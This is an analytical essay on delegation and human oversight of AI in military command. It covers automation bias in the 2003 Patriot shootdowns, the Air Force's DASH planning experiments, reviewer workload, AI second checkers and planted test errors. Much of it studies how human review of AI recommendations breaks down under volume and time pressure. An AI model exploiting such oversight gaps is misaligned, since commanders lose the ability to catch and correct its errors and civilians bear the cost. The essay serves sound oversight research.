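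Headquarters also has limited attention. If a brigade has 12 companies and each faces five decisions an hour, a commander who made them all would have to make one every minute. AI could sort these decisions by importance, but headquarters would still have to leave most of them to the companies or the software.

Jamming makes the RAND argument much stronger. If the link has been down for 20 minutes, an enemy column travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last reported position. The company watching the road knows where the column is, so headquarters has to delegate the decision to the company. But jamming also makes delegation riskier, because the company can't get information from headquarters, such as whether the battalion on its flank has withdrawn.

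Communication links often get worse without failing completely. Kott suggests that AI could then ration the remaining capacity, blocking surveillance video so that short messages with target coordinates get through. Units would receive the information they most need, and generals would lose the live video that tempts them to intervene.

A headquarters that lacks current information from its units might use a model to predict what they see, based on their last reports, the terrain and the enemy's habits. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a bridge is still standing. If thirty units are each approaching a bridge, it will be wrong about three of them on average, and headquarters won't know which three, while soldiers at each bridge can see whether it is standing.

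Such a model makes better use of the facts that reached headquarters, but it cannot supply missing ones. It will probably do worst when the enemy tries something new, which is also when a unit's initiative matters most. It could still help by predicting what neither headquarters nor the unit can see, such as what is behind the next hill. Prediction can also support delegation, because a unit could carry a model of what its commander would want. That model would also miss facts, namely anything the commander had learned since the link failed.

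The RAND argument therefore gives leaders a good reason to delegate, but it is a poor way to predict whether they will. A minister who fears a scandal may insist on deciding even when a captain knows more.

### Tight information, loose authority

To counter this temptation, Galey wants the Air Force to couple information tightly, so that everyone works from the same picture, and decision authority loosely, so that units need not wait for permission. The idea of coupling comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in high-risk technologies. In a *tightly coupled* system, steps depend on one another and follow quickly with little slack, so a small disruption can spread. In a *loosely coupled* system, the parts are more independent and can absorb a delay or an error.

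Delegating authority to approve strikes limits the delay when a headquarters fails. If one headquarters must approve 20 strikes and loses communications for half an hour, all 20 wait, but if five wings can each approve four, losing one wing's command post delays only four. Sharing information across the wings makes delegation safer, because commanders who know the same facts and intent are more likely to make compatible decisions.

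Galey's main historical example is the Battle of Britain in 1940. The Royal Air Force linked its radar stations and ground observers to filter rooms, which combined their reports, and to sector stations, which controlled the fighters. This gave all of Fighter Command a shared picture of incoming German raids. But the sector stations launched the fighters and steered them towards the raids without waiting for central direction from London.

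Britain was defending, and an offensive may need more central coordination. Galey therefore adds the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. Planners set priorities for the whole air campaign centrally, but once it began, local air commanders redirected fighter-bombers as the Germans moved. Galey also cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a single commander directed the air campaign but airborne controllers often redirected aircraft. These cases show that the arrangement can work, but Galey chose successful campaigns and does not compare them with campaigns that shared information, delegated decisions and still failed.

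Galey would leave senior leaders the decisions that carry a high risk of escalation, use extremely scarce assets or have irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to keep any other decision central would have to justify it. Planners should keep this list short, because if they treat every target as politically critical, every decision will move up. They should also write simpler plans. When an operation depends on exact timing, any small deviation looks dangerous, and commanders take back control.

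Galey's proposal still gives generals the live picture that tempts them to intervene. Staying silent would also sometimes be wrong. A general who notices a bus beside the target should say so, even if someone else has the authority to strike. Command by negation is a partial solution, since a senior leader could still stop a strike but could no longer choose targets or methods. A force could also record every intervention and review later whether it helped.

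Shared information can also spread errors. If software labels a bus as a missile launcher, a tightly coupled network puts the mistake on every map within seconds. Three headquarters may then seem to confirm the launcher when all three are looking at the same label. Perrow's warning about disruptions that spread applies to shared information as much as to the chain of approval. The network therefore needs people to compare reports before they circulate, as staff in the filter rooms did.

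### When the subordinate is a machine

Galey writes about human subordinates, and the case for delegating to machines is weaker. A captain may know things that nobody has recorded, whereas everything a drone detects is already data, which headquarters can receive in full if the link is good enough. The remaining reasons to let the drone decide are that the link may fail or that headquarters may take too long.

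Machines can also make the same mistake at the same time. Nichols points out that one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, whereas a thousand agents may share the same model and the same flaw. Suppose 40 lieutenants each have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a decoy for a tank, and their mistakes are independent. On average two will be fooled, and it is extremely unlikely that all 40 will be. If 40 drones running the same program have the same 5 per cent chance, but all see the same decoy and respond alike, the average is still two, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 40 are fooled, and otherwise none is. In Perrow's terms, the shared software has made their decisions tightly coupled again, even though each drone seems to decide for itself.

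Giving machines more authority can move decisions up to senior leaders, even when it appears to hand them to units. Whoever sets the minimum confidence score at which a drone may attack makes part of the decision to attack for every drone with that setting. A software update can change how a thousand drones behave overnight, while no general could change the behaviour of a thousand lieutenants that quickly. Senior leaders gain this control only if they know what the settings do.

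Central control of the software improves safety by letting engineers who find a flaw correct it in every copy. A force could also give its teams different models, so that one decoy is less likely to fool them all. Or it could limit how many machines may act on the same model before a person checks the results. Both measures would cost money or slow operations.

### Three designs for an AI-enabled staff

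Small headquarters with AI agents are central to the hope that AI will push decisions down to units. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a CSIS study, compares three designs for such headquarters. All three would replace much of today's staff, whose division into sections such as intelligence, operations and supply dates back to Napoleon's time.

In the *networked* staff, each section keeps a few officers, who work with an AI agent for their function and check its output. In the *relational* staff, competing teams of agents each produce a complete plan, and a human, probably the commander, chooses one. In the *adaptive* staff, a small group of people works with a planning agent, while other agents test the plan against supplies, readiness and enemy movements and keep sending back corrections.

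The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini access to more than 200 texts, including American and Chinese doctrine, military history and the sociology behind the designs. The models helped develop each design, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a large missile and air strike, and an amphibious landing. Experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops, with about ten officers in each. The scores came from the models, which produced 90 scores for each design.

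| Design | Blockade | Missile and air strike | Landing | Reported overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The adaptive staff scored highest overall, and the study recommends starting experiments with it. But its reported overall score does not match the average of its three campaign scores, which is 4.23, although the reported scores for the other two designs do match their averages. With that average, the adaptive staff would still lead, but by 0.33 points instead of 0.49.

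It also lost the landing campaign to the relational staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer nevertheless write in their key findings that it scored highest "across all models and scenarios", and Asia Times reported that it outperformed the alternatives in each case. The loss matters because the relational staff relies most on one person's judgement. Jensen and Strohmeyer think such a person could be an irreplaceable safeguard early in a blockade, when a local clash might start a wider war. They cite Soviet submarine commanders who showed restraint during the Cold War.

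The scores show which written description three language models preferred after reading a particular set of texts. The study reports that the differences between the designs are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to come from random variation in the models' answers. But the ninety answers don't show that any of the designs would work in battle. All three models could favour words such as "feedback" and "adaptive". They had also written about the designs' strengths and weaknesses before scoring them, which may have affected the scores.

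The scoring compared the new designs only with one another, so it cannot support the study's claim that small staffs produce more viable options faster than existing ones. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's page for the study, discloses that the Pentagon's chief AI office supported the work and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the researchers used. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and want years of wargames to test the designs. A useful wargame would give human staffs the same battle with and without AI agents, jam their communications partway through, and count their mistakes as well as the plans they produce.

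Such a test should also check what the officers learned. Jensen and Strohmeyer worry that agents could destroy much of the value of planning, which comes partly from the effort itself. Officers who have spent two days arguing about a river crossing know why they rejected the northern ford. If agents produce the plan in a minute, the officers may not know enough to change it themselves when the southern ford floods and the network is down.

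### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

A small staff still has to cope with reports from the whole force. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article for the US Army War College, Matei and Reed (2025) propose using AI to *condense* video, messages and sensor data from the field into organised records that show how people, places and events are related. The AI would then *distil* those records into short answers, warnings and recommendations suited to the needs of each level of command.

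The commander starts by choosing three to five questions whose answers would affect the next decision, such as whether a supply route is open. Simple rules can raise an alert when a sensor detects damage to a bridge, while people and machines work together on harder questions, such as whether the enemy is preparing to attack. In one example, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets a single message that the main supply route is compromised, and the software recommends an alternative within four hours.

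Matei and Reed have good reason to cut the volume of information. They cite research in which more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. Short messages also get through a weak radio link more easily than video.

Matei and Reed's scheme conflicts with Galey's. Galey wants subordinates to share their commander's picture of the situation so that they can anticipate what the commander would do. Matei and Reed want higher headquarters to have access to full detail and tactical units to receive only selected information. They intend this to protect initiative, but it could weaken it, because a captain who sees only what the software has selected is in a poor position to argue with a general who can see everything.

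A summary can be accurate and still leave out something important. Suppose the thirty-first of the 40 reports about bridges also mentions families with carts crowding onto the alternative road. The software leaves this out because none of the commander's questions was about civilians. The commander sends fuel trucks down a road full of refugees, and enemy aircraft follow the trucks. A reviewer who checked only whether the main route was closed would have approved the summary.

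Summaries can also hide disagreement. A summary of 35 reports that a bridge has fallen and five that trucks are still crossing it will most likely read "bridge destroyed", but the five may be the only recent ones. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects AI to let commanders spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. They can do that only if the summary shows how old the reports are, which ones conflict and what is missing.

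Matei and Reed recognise that transparency can tempt leaders to micromanage tactical decisions, and they want people to review whether alerts are accurate. But the measures they propose are mostly about speed, such as how much data arrives, how long the software takes to process it and how long the force takes to act. They cite a student simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the time from detection to firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. They would also track how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, as a sign of trust, but that rate would also be high if commanders accepted recommendations without reading them.

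None of these measures would detect the missing refugees. An officer could find such omissions by reading a random sample of the original reports and asking whether anything left out of the summaries would have changed the decision. Each summary should link to its sources, and units need a way to send a message that the software must deliver unaltered. These checks would take some of the time the summaries save.

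### The Chinese debate

Chinese military researchers also expect new technology and large amounts of data to put increasing demands on human decision-makers, and some recommend mission command as the solution, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), who summarise their longer RAND study *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*. But China's army belongs to the Communist Party, and mission command conflicts with Beijing's strong preference for political control through centralised command. The RAND researchers therefore expect China to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely.

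The People's Liberation Army divides authority between military commanders and the party, which slows decisions. It also has a habit of micromanagement, so front-line units might gain autonomy in name only. Breaking Defense quotes Kaushal on the "Five Incapables", the army's own list of its officers' weaknesses, which includes junior officers' inability to operate under uncertainty. A leader who believes this has a reason to keep decisions at the top, which would give junior officers little chance to improve.

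AI offers Chinese leaders a way to avoid that problem without trusting junior officers. Kevin Pollpeter of the research organisation CNA said that many Chinese military writers imagine AI as a kind of chief of staff that would generate options for a commander to choose from. Nichols goes further, writing that China is testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts. If such systems worked, the party could speed up decisions without giving officers more freedom, at least while communications links lasted.

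The RAND researchers describe three possible futures. If China fully adopted mission command, its forces would become faster and harder to disable by attacking their headquarters, which might make its leaders more willing to use force. If it kept centralised command, its decisions would remain slower and less flexible. In the intermediate case, senior leaders might endorse delegation while mid-level commanders distrusted their subordinates. Some units would then act freely, while others received orders directly from senior commanders who bypassed the levels between them (skip-echelon command).

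The middle case could be the most dangerous in a crisis. Some units might exceed their authority, and neither Beijing nor Washington would know whether an aggressive move was an order or a local decision. The RAND researchers therefore recommend keeping communication channels open with Chinese military leaders in case units act without authorisation. American strategists usually hope to cut an opponent's headquarters off from its units, but in such a crisis they might need that headquarters to call its units back.

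## Can people review recommendations as fast as machines produce them?

At every level of command, people making decisions increasingly have to judge recommendations from software. A person who approves strikes, vetoes plans or checks summaries is a safeguard only if they can recognise a bad recommendation in the time available. This gets harder as the software improves, because recommendations arrive faster and errors become rarer and less obvious.

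### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs a correct picture of the situation, a sense of when the system is likely to fail, the authority to stop it, and enough time to act. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws similar requirements from earlier research on people who supervise machines.

Suppose software recommends a strike on three trucks at dusk. To judge the recommendation properly, an officer has to know that a friendly supply convoy is due on the same road and that the software tends to mistake fuel tankers for missile carriers in poor light. The officer also needs permission to refuse and a few minutes to get a second image. An officer who has all of this except the news about the convoy will probably approve the strike.

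Reliable automation weakens all four. People who assemble a picture of the battle themselves remember which reports conflicted. They take in less when they watch software do it. The human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described this "out-of-the-loop" problem in 1995. People who only monitor a system notice its failures later, and then need time to work out what it has been doing before they can step in. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

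Reviewers of a reliable system also see few failures. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations and two bad ones knows little about what a bad one looks like and has little reason to keep looking for one. If the software has since changed, even those two examples may be misleading.

Officers keep the same formal authority but may find it harder to use. They may have to explain the delay to a superior if they reject advice from a system with a good record, but they rarely have to explain accepting it.

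A person who supervises many machines has little time for each. A rule of thumb in robotics estimates how many robots an operator can handle by dividing the time a robot can work unattended by the time it then needs from the operator, and adding one. If a drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten. But the rule assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If three drones find doubtful targets in the same minute, the operator has 20 seconds for each and may spend most of that working out where the drone is. Richard and colleagues report that in studies of remote supervision, the time available was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people took over successfully, and often mattered more than their experience.

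### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its software classifies the objects its radar detects.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad, and the aircraft's flight path fit them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment, which had probably failed, and got no reply.

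The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information, training and time to review the software's classification properly. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture that their battalion headquarters had. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming for them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

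On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system was showing an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers into a ready state, apparently in preparation, but the crew had left the battery in automatic mode, so it fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but the Iraqis launched only nine ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

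When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even very accurate software produces a worrying share of false alarms. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew only how rarely the software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles would have trusted its warnings far too much.

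*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that people may also rely too much on software because their procedures require it. In that case, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault, and warning operators about automation bias will not fix the problem. This explanation seems to fit the Patriot crews at least as well as automation bias does.

### How often people follow wrong advice

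Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Kahn and colleagues tested for errors of commission in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

The cadets had to judge from the shape of each aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", with a note that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. They could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

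When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as knowledge of AI. These figures are from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5 per cent) as when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public's rate was about the same in both cases.

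This result is encouraging, and military training may explain it, although the study could not establish the cause. But the advice was wrong about half the time, and each cadet judged only ten aircraft after the practice rounds, so nobody had weeks of good advice to make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer using a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time may therefore be more easily misled than the cadets were. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, which matter when software filters the targets or warnings an officer sees.

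The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds, and about 524 of those should have come with AI advice. According to the paper, the analysis includes only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But it covers 516 rounds, which is so close to 524 that it seems to include advice that agreed with the first answer too. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

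Distrusting a correct system can be disastrous. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Training that only warns people against trusting machines could make such mistakes more likely.

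Medical studies give a better idea of what time pressure does to experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but the rate of automation bias was 7 per cent. These were cases in which an expert made a correct assessment and then changed it because of wrong AI advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. The time limit did not make these cases more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

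The experts also moved towards the AI's number without fully adopting it, an effect called anchoring. Researchers often measure this as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, the AI suggests 60 and the expert settles on 50, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight ranges from 0, when the expert ignores the advice, to 1, when the expert adopts it completely. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and had more influence under the time limit. An officer who reviews a computer's estimate of civilian casualties could be drawn towards its number in the same way, and would feel that they had judged independently.

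Studies that use ordinary volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Three studies of experts doing work like their own found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none also tested experts on such work. Trained officers who care about the outcome may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the public, although the Patriot crews were also trained and doing their own job.

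Motivation helps less when the reviewer does not know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or wrong with no obvious failure. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Similarly, an officer might zoom in on a truck for two minutes and confirm that it is an enemy model without learning that friendly troops had captured it that morning.

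*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that most research on overseeing AI consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. That research therefore gives little idea of how many errors officers would catch in their third week of night shifts.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has measured how quickly AI can produce military plans in a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks, and the managers try the tools in simulated fights.

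The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing a weapon and aircraft for each target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to look at the 6,000 that one tool produced in an hour.

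The department said the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, was more cautious. The general said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The general gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct. A reviewer who checked the range, fuel and warhead but not the weather report would miss that mistake.

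The third experiment, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

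Henley does not define "viable and tactically valid" or explain who did the scoring. The closest thing to a definition is in the Air Force's request for proposals, published on BidNet Direct. The Air Force planned to assess the speed, correctness and completeness of decisions, the opportunities that teams missed, and the operators' confidence. A valid plan was presumably one that could work, with enough fuel, suitable weapons and supporting aircraft in the right place. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, listed risk, fuel, time, forces and routes among the things the software considered. His list did not include civilian harm or proportionality, so a plan could apparently count as valid without anyone judging whether it was lawful.

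The comparison also favoured the software in several ways, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems, after a briefing package of about 20 pages. People forgot or misremembered parts of the package, while the best tools retained all of it. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The data were unclassified approximations, and staff introduced weather effects by hand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

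The published results show that the best tool could outperform stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but they do not include how many bad machine plans people caught. People who produced valid plans less than half the time would be reviewing plans that were valid 97 per cent of the time. Spotting a flaw may be easier than writing a plan, but the reviewers would also reject some good plans. If they caught half of the bad plans and wrongly rejected a tenth of the good ones, then out of 100 plans they would on average stop one or two bad ones and discard about ten good ones. Bad plans would fall from 3 per cent of all plans to about 1.7 per cent of those approved. Whether that reduction justifies discarding good plans depends on how much harm a bad plan could do.

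One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased their trust in it. Greater trust is good as long as people treat the outputs as drafts and complete the missing 20%, but busy staff could start sending them out unchanged.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three tools, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and drew up plans. A battle manager said a task that had taken 50 minutes to an hour now took about a fifth of that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). But each tool can add errors to the plan. If each of three tools were right 97 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, about 9 per cent of final plans would contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who saw only the finished plan would have to work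 out which tool had made the mistake.

The Air Force has since studied how AI affects operators' mental workload. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, lead researcher Elizabeth Frost says that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Henley gives no figures for errors caught. Freed attention improves review only if commanders let operators use it for checking instead of asking them for more plans.

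### When the number of recommendations quadruples

Review can deteriorate quickly when recommendations arrive faster. In an invented example, five reviewers together receive 60 recommendations an hour and spend four minutes on each. This takes 240 of their combined 300 minutes, or 80 per cent, which leaves some time for difficult cases. If the software starts producing 240 recommendations an hour, the same five people have 75 seconds to review each one, even if they work without a break.

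Suppose that 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have four minutes for each recommendation but only 30 per cent when they have 75 seconds.

| Arrangement | Errors per hour | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 recommendations, four minutes each | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 240 recommendations, 75 seconds each | 4.8 | 1.44 | 3.36 |
| 240 recommendations, a fifth reviewed for four minutes, errors evenly spread | 4.8 | 0.77 | 4.03 |
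| The same, but the chosen fifth contains three-quarters of the errors | 4.8 | 2.88 | 1.92 |

Recommendations rise fourfold, but missed errors rise fourteenfold. The team used to miss about one error every four hours and now misses about one every 18 minutes, even though the software is no less accurate and someone still approves every recommendation. To keep the original standard, the force would need 20 reviewers instead of five.

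If errors are evenly spread, reviewing a fifth of the recommendations properly catches fewer errors than glancing at all of them, because nobody looks at the other 192. With these numbers, reviewing a fifth properly catches more only if that fifth contains at least 37.5 per cent of the errors.

Selective review can still prevent more harm even when it catches fewer errors. Suppose errors are evenly spread, but the fifth of strikes chosen for review are those in towns, where a wrong strike kills ten civilians on average, compared with one elsewhere. Quick review of every strike would miss errors that kill about 9.4 civilians an hour. Careful review of the town strikes alone would reduce that to about 5.8, although reviewers would miss more errors in total. This works only if reviewers know in advance which strikes are most dangerous to civilians. If a list wrongly placed a crowded farmhouse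 outside the town, nobody would review the strike on it.

### Choosing which cases to review

The software could pick out the cases that need review, for example by flagging recommendations to which it assigns low confidence. This works if its mistakes tend to have low confidence scores, but it won't flag mistakes with high scores.

Systems that are almost equally accurate can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 240 recommendations an hour, people would have to review 94 from the first system and 71 from the second. An armed force that bought the slightly more accurate system without testing how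 much review it required could need more reviewers.

A simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments suggests that people should also check some cases the software has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only cases flagged by AI with combining flagged cases and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for reducing errors with AI-only review and 25 with the combination. Even when it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27, because there were some types of error it could not detect. Random checks of unflagged targets are more valuable in war than in welfare offices, because an enemy who learned what triggers a flag would try to avoid it.

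### Second reviewers and planted errors

Having a second person review each recommendation helps only if the force also adds reviewers. If two of the five reviewers in the example had to check each recommendation, everyone's workload would double, leaving them less than 38 seconds per check. As with any extra check, the second reviewer also needs information that the first lacks.

The rule for combining their judgements also matters, because people tend to miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that data labellers missed more targets when targets were rarer. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced mistakes, but it did not reduce missed targets in an experiment where 10 per cent of cases were targets. Individuals in that experiment missed more than half of the targets, so a majority was likely to miss them too.

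If three reviewers work independently and each misses 60 per cent of bad recommendations, a majority vote would miss about 65 per cent, which is worse than one reviewer alone. If any one of them could stop a strike, they would miss only about 22 per cent, because all three would have to miss the same error. This rule would also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good recommendations, the three together would hold up about 14 per cent of them. For strikes that can wait, a single objection should probably be enough to pause the strike while someone looks again.

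An AI model could act as the second reviewer and would have time to look at everything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked financial figures in another AI's drafts, which contained deliberate mistakes. It caught none when it could not look anything up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. A similar checker might have noticed the cloud over the infrared weapon's target if it had access to the weather report. It would be much less useful if it relied on the same faulty database as the software that made the plan.

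Planting errors deals more directly with the problem that real ones are rare. At the original workload, each reviewer in the example sees a real error only about once every four hours. If supervisors added five false recommendations an hour in total, errors would make up almost 10 per cent of what reviewers saw instead of 2 per cent. Reviewers would have more reason to stay alert, and supervisors would learn how many of the planted errors they catch. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

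The extra recommendations would raise the reviewers' load from 80 to about 87 per cent. They would also have to be realistic, because if the planted errors were all obvious, such as a strike on a hospital, reviewers would learn to spot those and might still miss subtler ones, such as the infrared weapon in cloud. The planted targets must also never reach a weapon. It would be safest to use them in exercises and for planned strikes, with software that automatically withdraws each one after the reviewer's decision, and to keep them out of urgent defence.

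### Displays of uncertainty and records of rejection

Showing reviewers how uncertain the software is may help, but better displays do not always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but important errors when a display listed an AI agent's steps at length. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Richard and colleagues report that transparency often improves people's awareness and performance, but that explanations can increase over-reliance by making an answer seem more plausible.

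The most useful display would probably point to something the reviewer can check. A note such as "Last image 40 minutes old, no check for friendly convoys" shows an officer what is missing and where to look, whereas "Confidence: 91 per cent" leaves the officer little to do except accept or refuse. A display could also show the software's record in similar conditions, since the West Point cadets responded to labels describing how well an adviser had been tested. But the experiment assigned those labels regardless of whether the advice was right, so it cannot show that they improve accuracy, and reviewers would trust a misleading record as much as a true one.

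A record of how often people reject recommendations, and why, can show whether they are really reviewing them. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping one, but warn that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. In the example, reviewers who caught 80 per cent of errors would correctly reject 1.6 per cent of recommendations, while those who caught 30 per cent would reject 0.6 per cent. A headquarters that saw only the falling rejection rate might conclude that the software had improved.

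Planting errors among the recommendations would help distinguish between these explanations. If the rejection rate falls but reviewers still catch most of the planted errors, the software has probably improved. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they are probably overloaded or have stopped looking closely. Reviewers' reasons for rejecting recommendations can also help engineers improve the software if they are specific, such as "friendly unit nearby" rather than "not convinced", because they can show what data the software lacked. Supervisors should also check a sample of rejected recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

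These measurements are useful only if someone has the authority to act on them. A commander could set a minimum catch rate in advance and reduce the number of recommendations whenever reviewers fell below it. Some civilian developers already limit what people have to supervise. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A commander under attack would find such a limit much harder to keep, so the order should also specify which recommendations the software may hold back and which it must still pass on.

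## Can a commander's intent be given to machines and tested?

Commanders who can't review recommendations as fast as machines produce them can still try to govern the machines through orders given in advance. This works only if the machines act on what the commander meant. An order to a person can be short because the person already knows much of what the superior would want. Someone has to supply that knowledge to an AI agent in another form, then test whether the agent acts on it.

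### What human subordinates bring to an order

Suppose a colonel orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until a hospital convoy has crossed, and the lieutenant then learns that the convoy has taken another road. The order, read literally, would now require holding the bridge indefinitely. Almost any lieutenant would realise that the order had lost its purpose and call the colonel, or start preparing to leave if the radio was dead.

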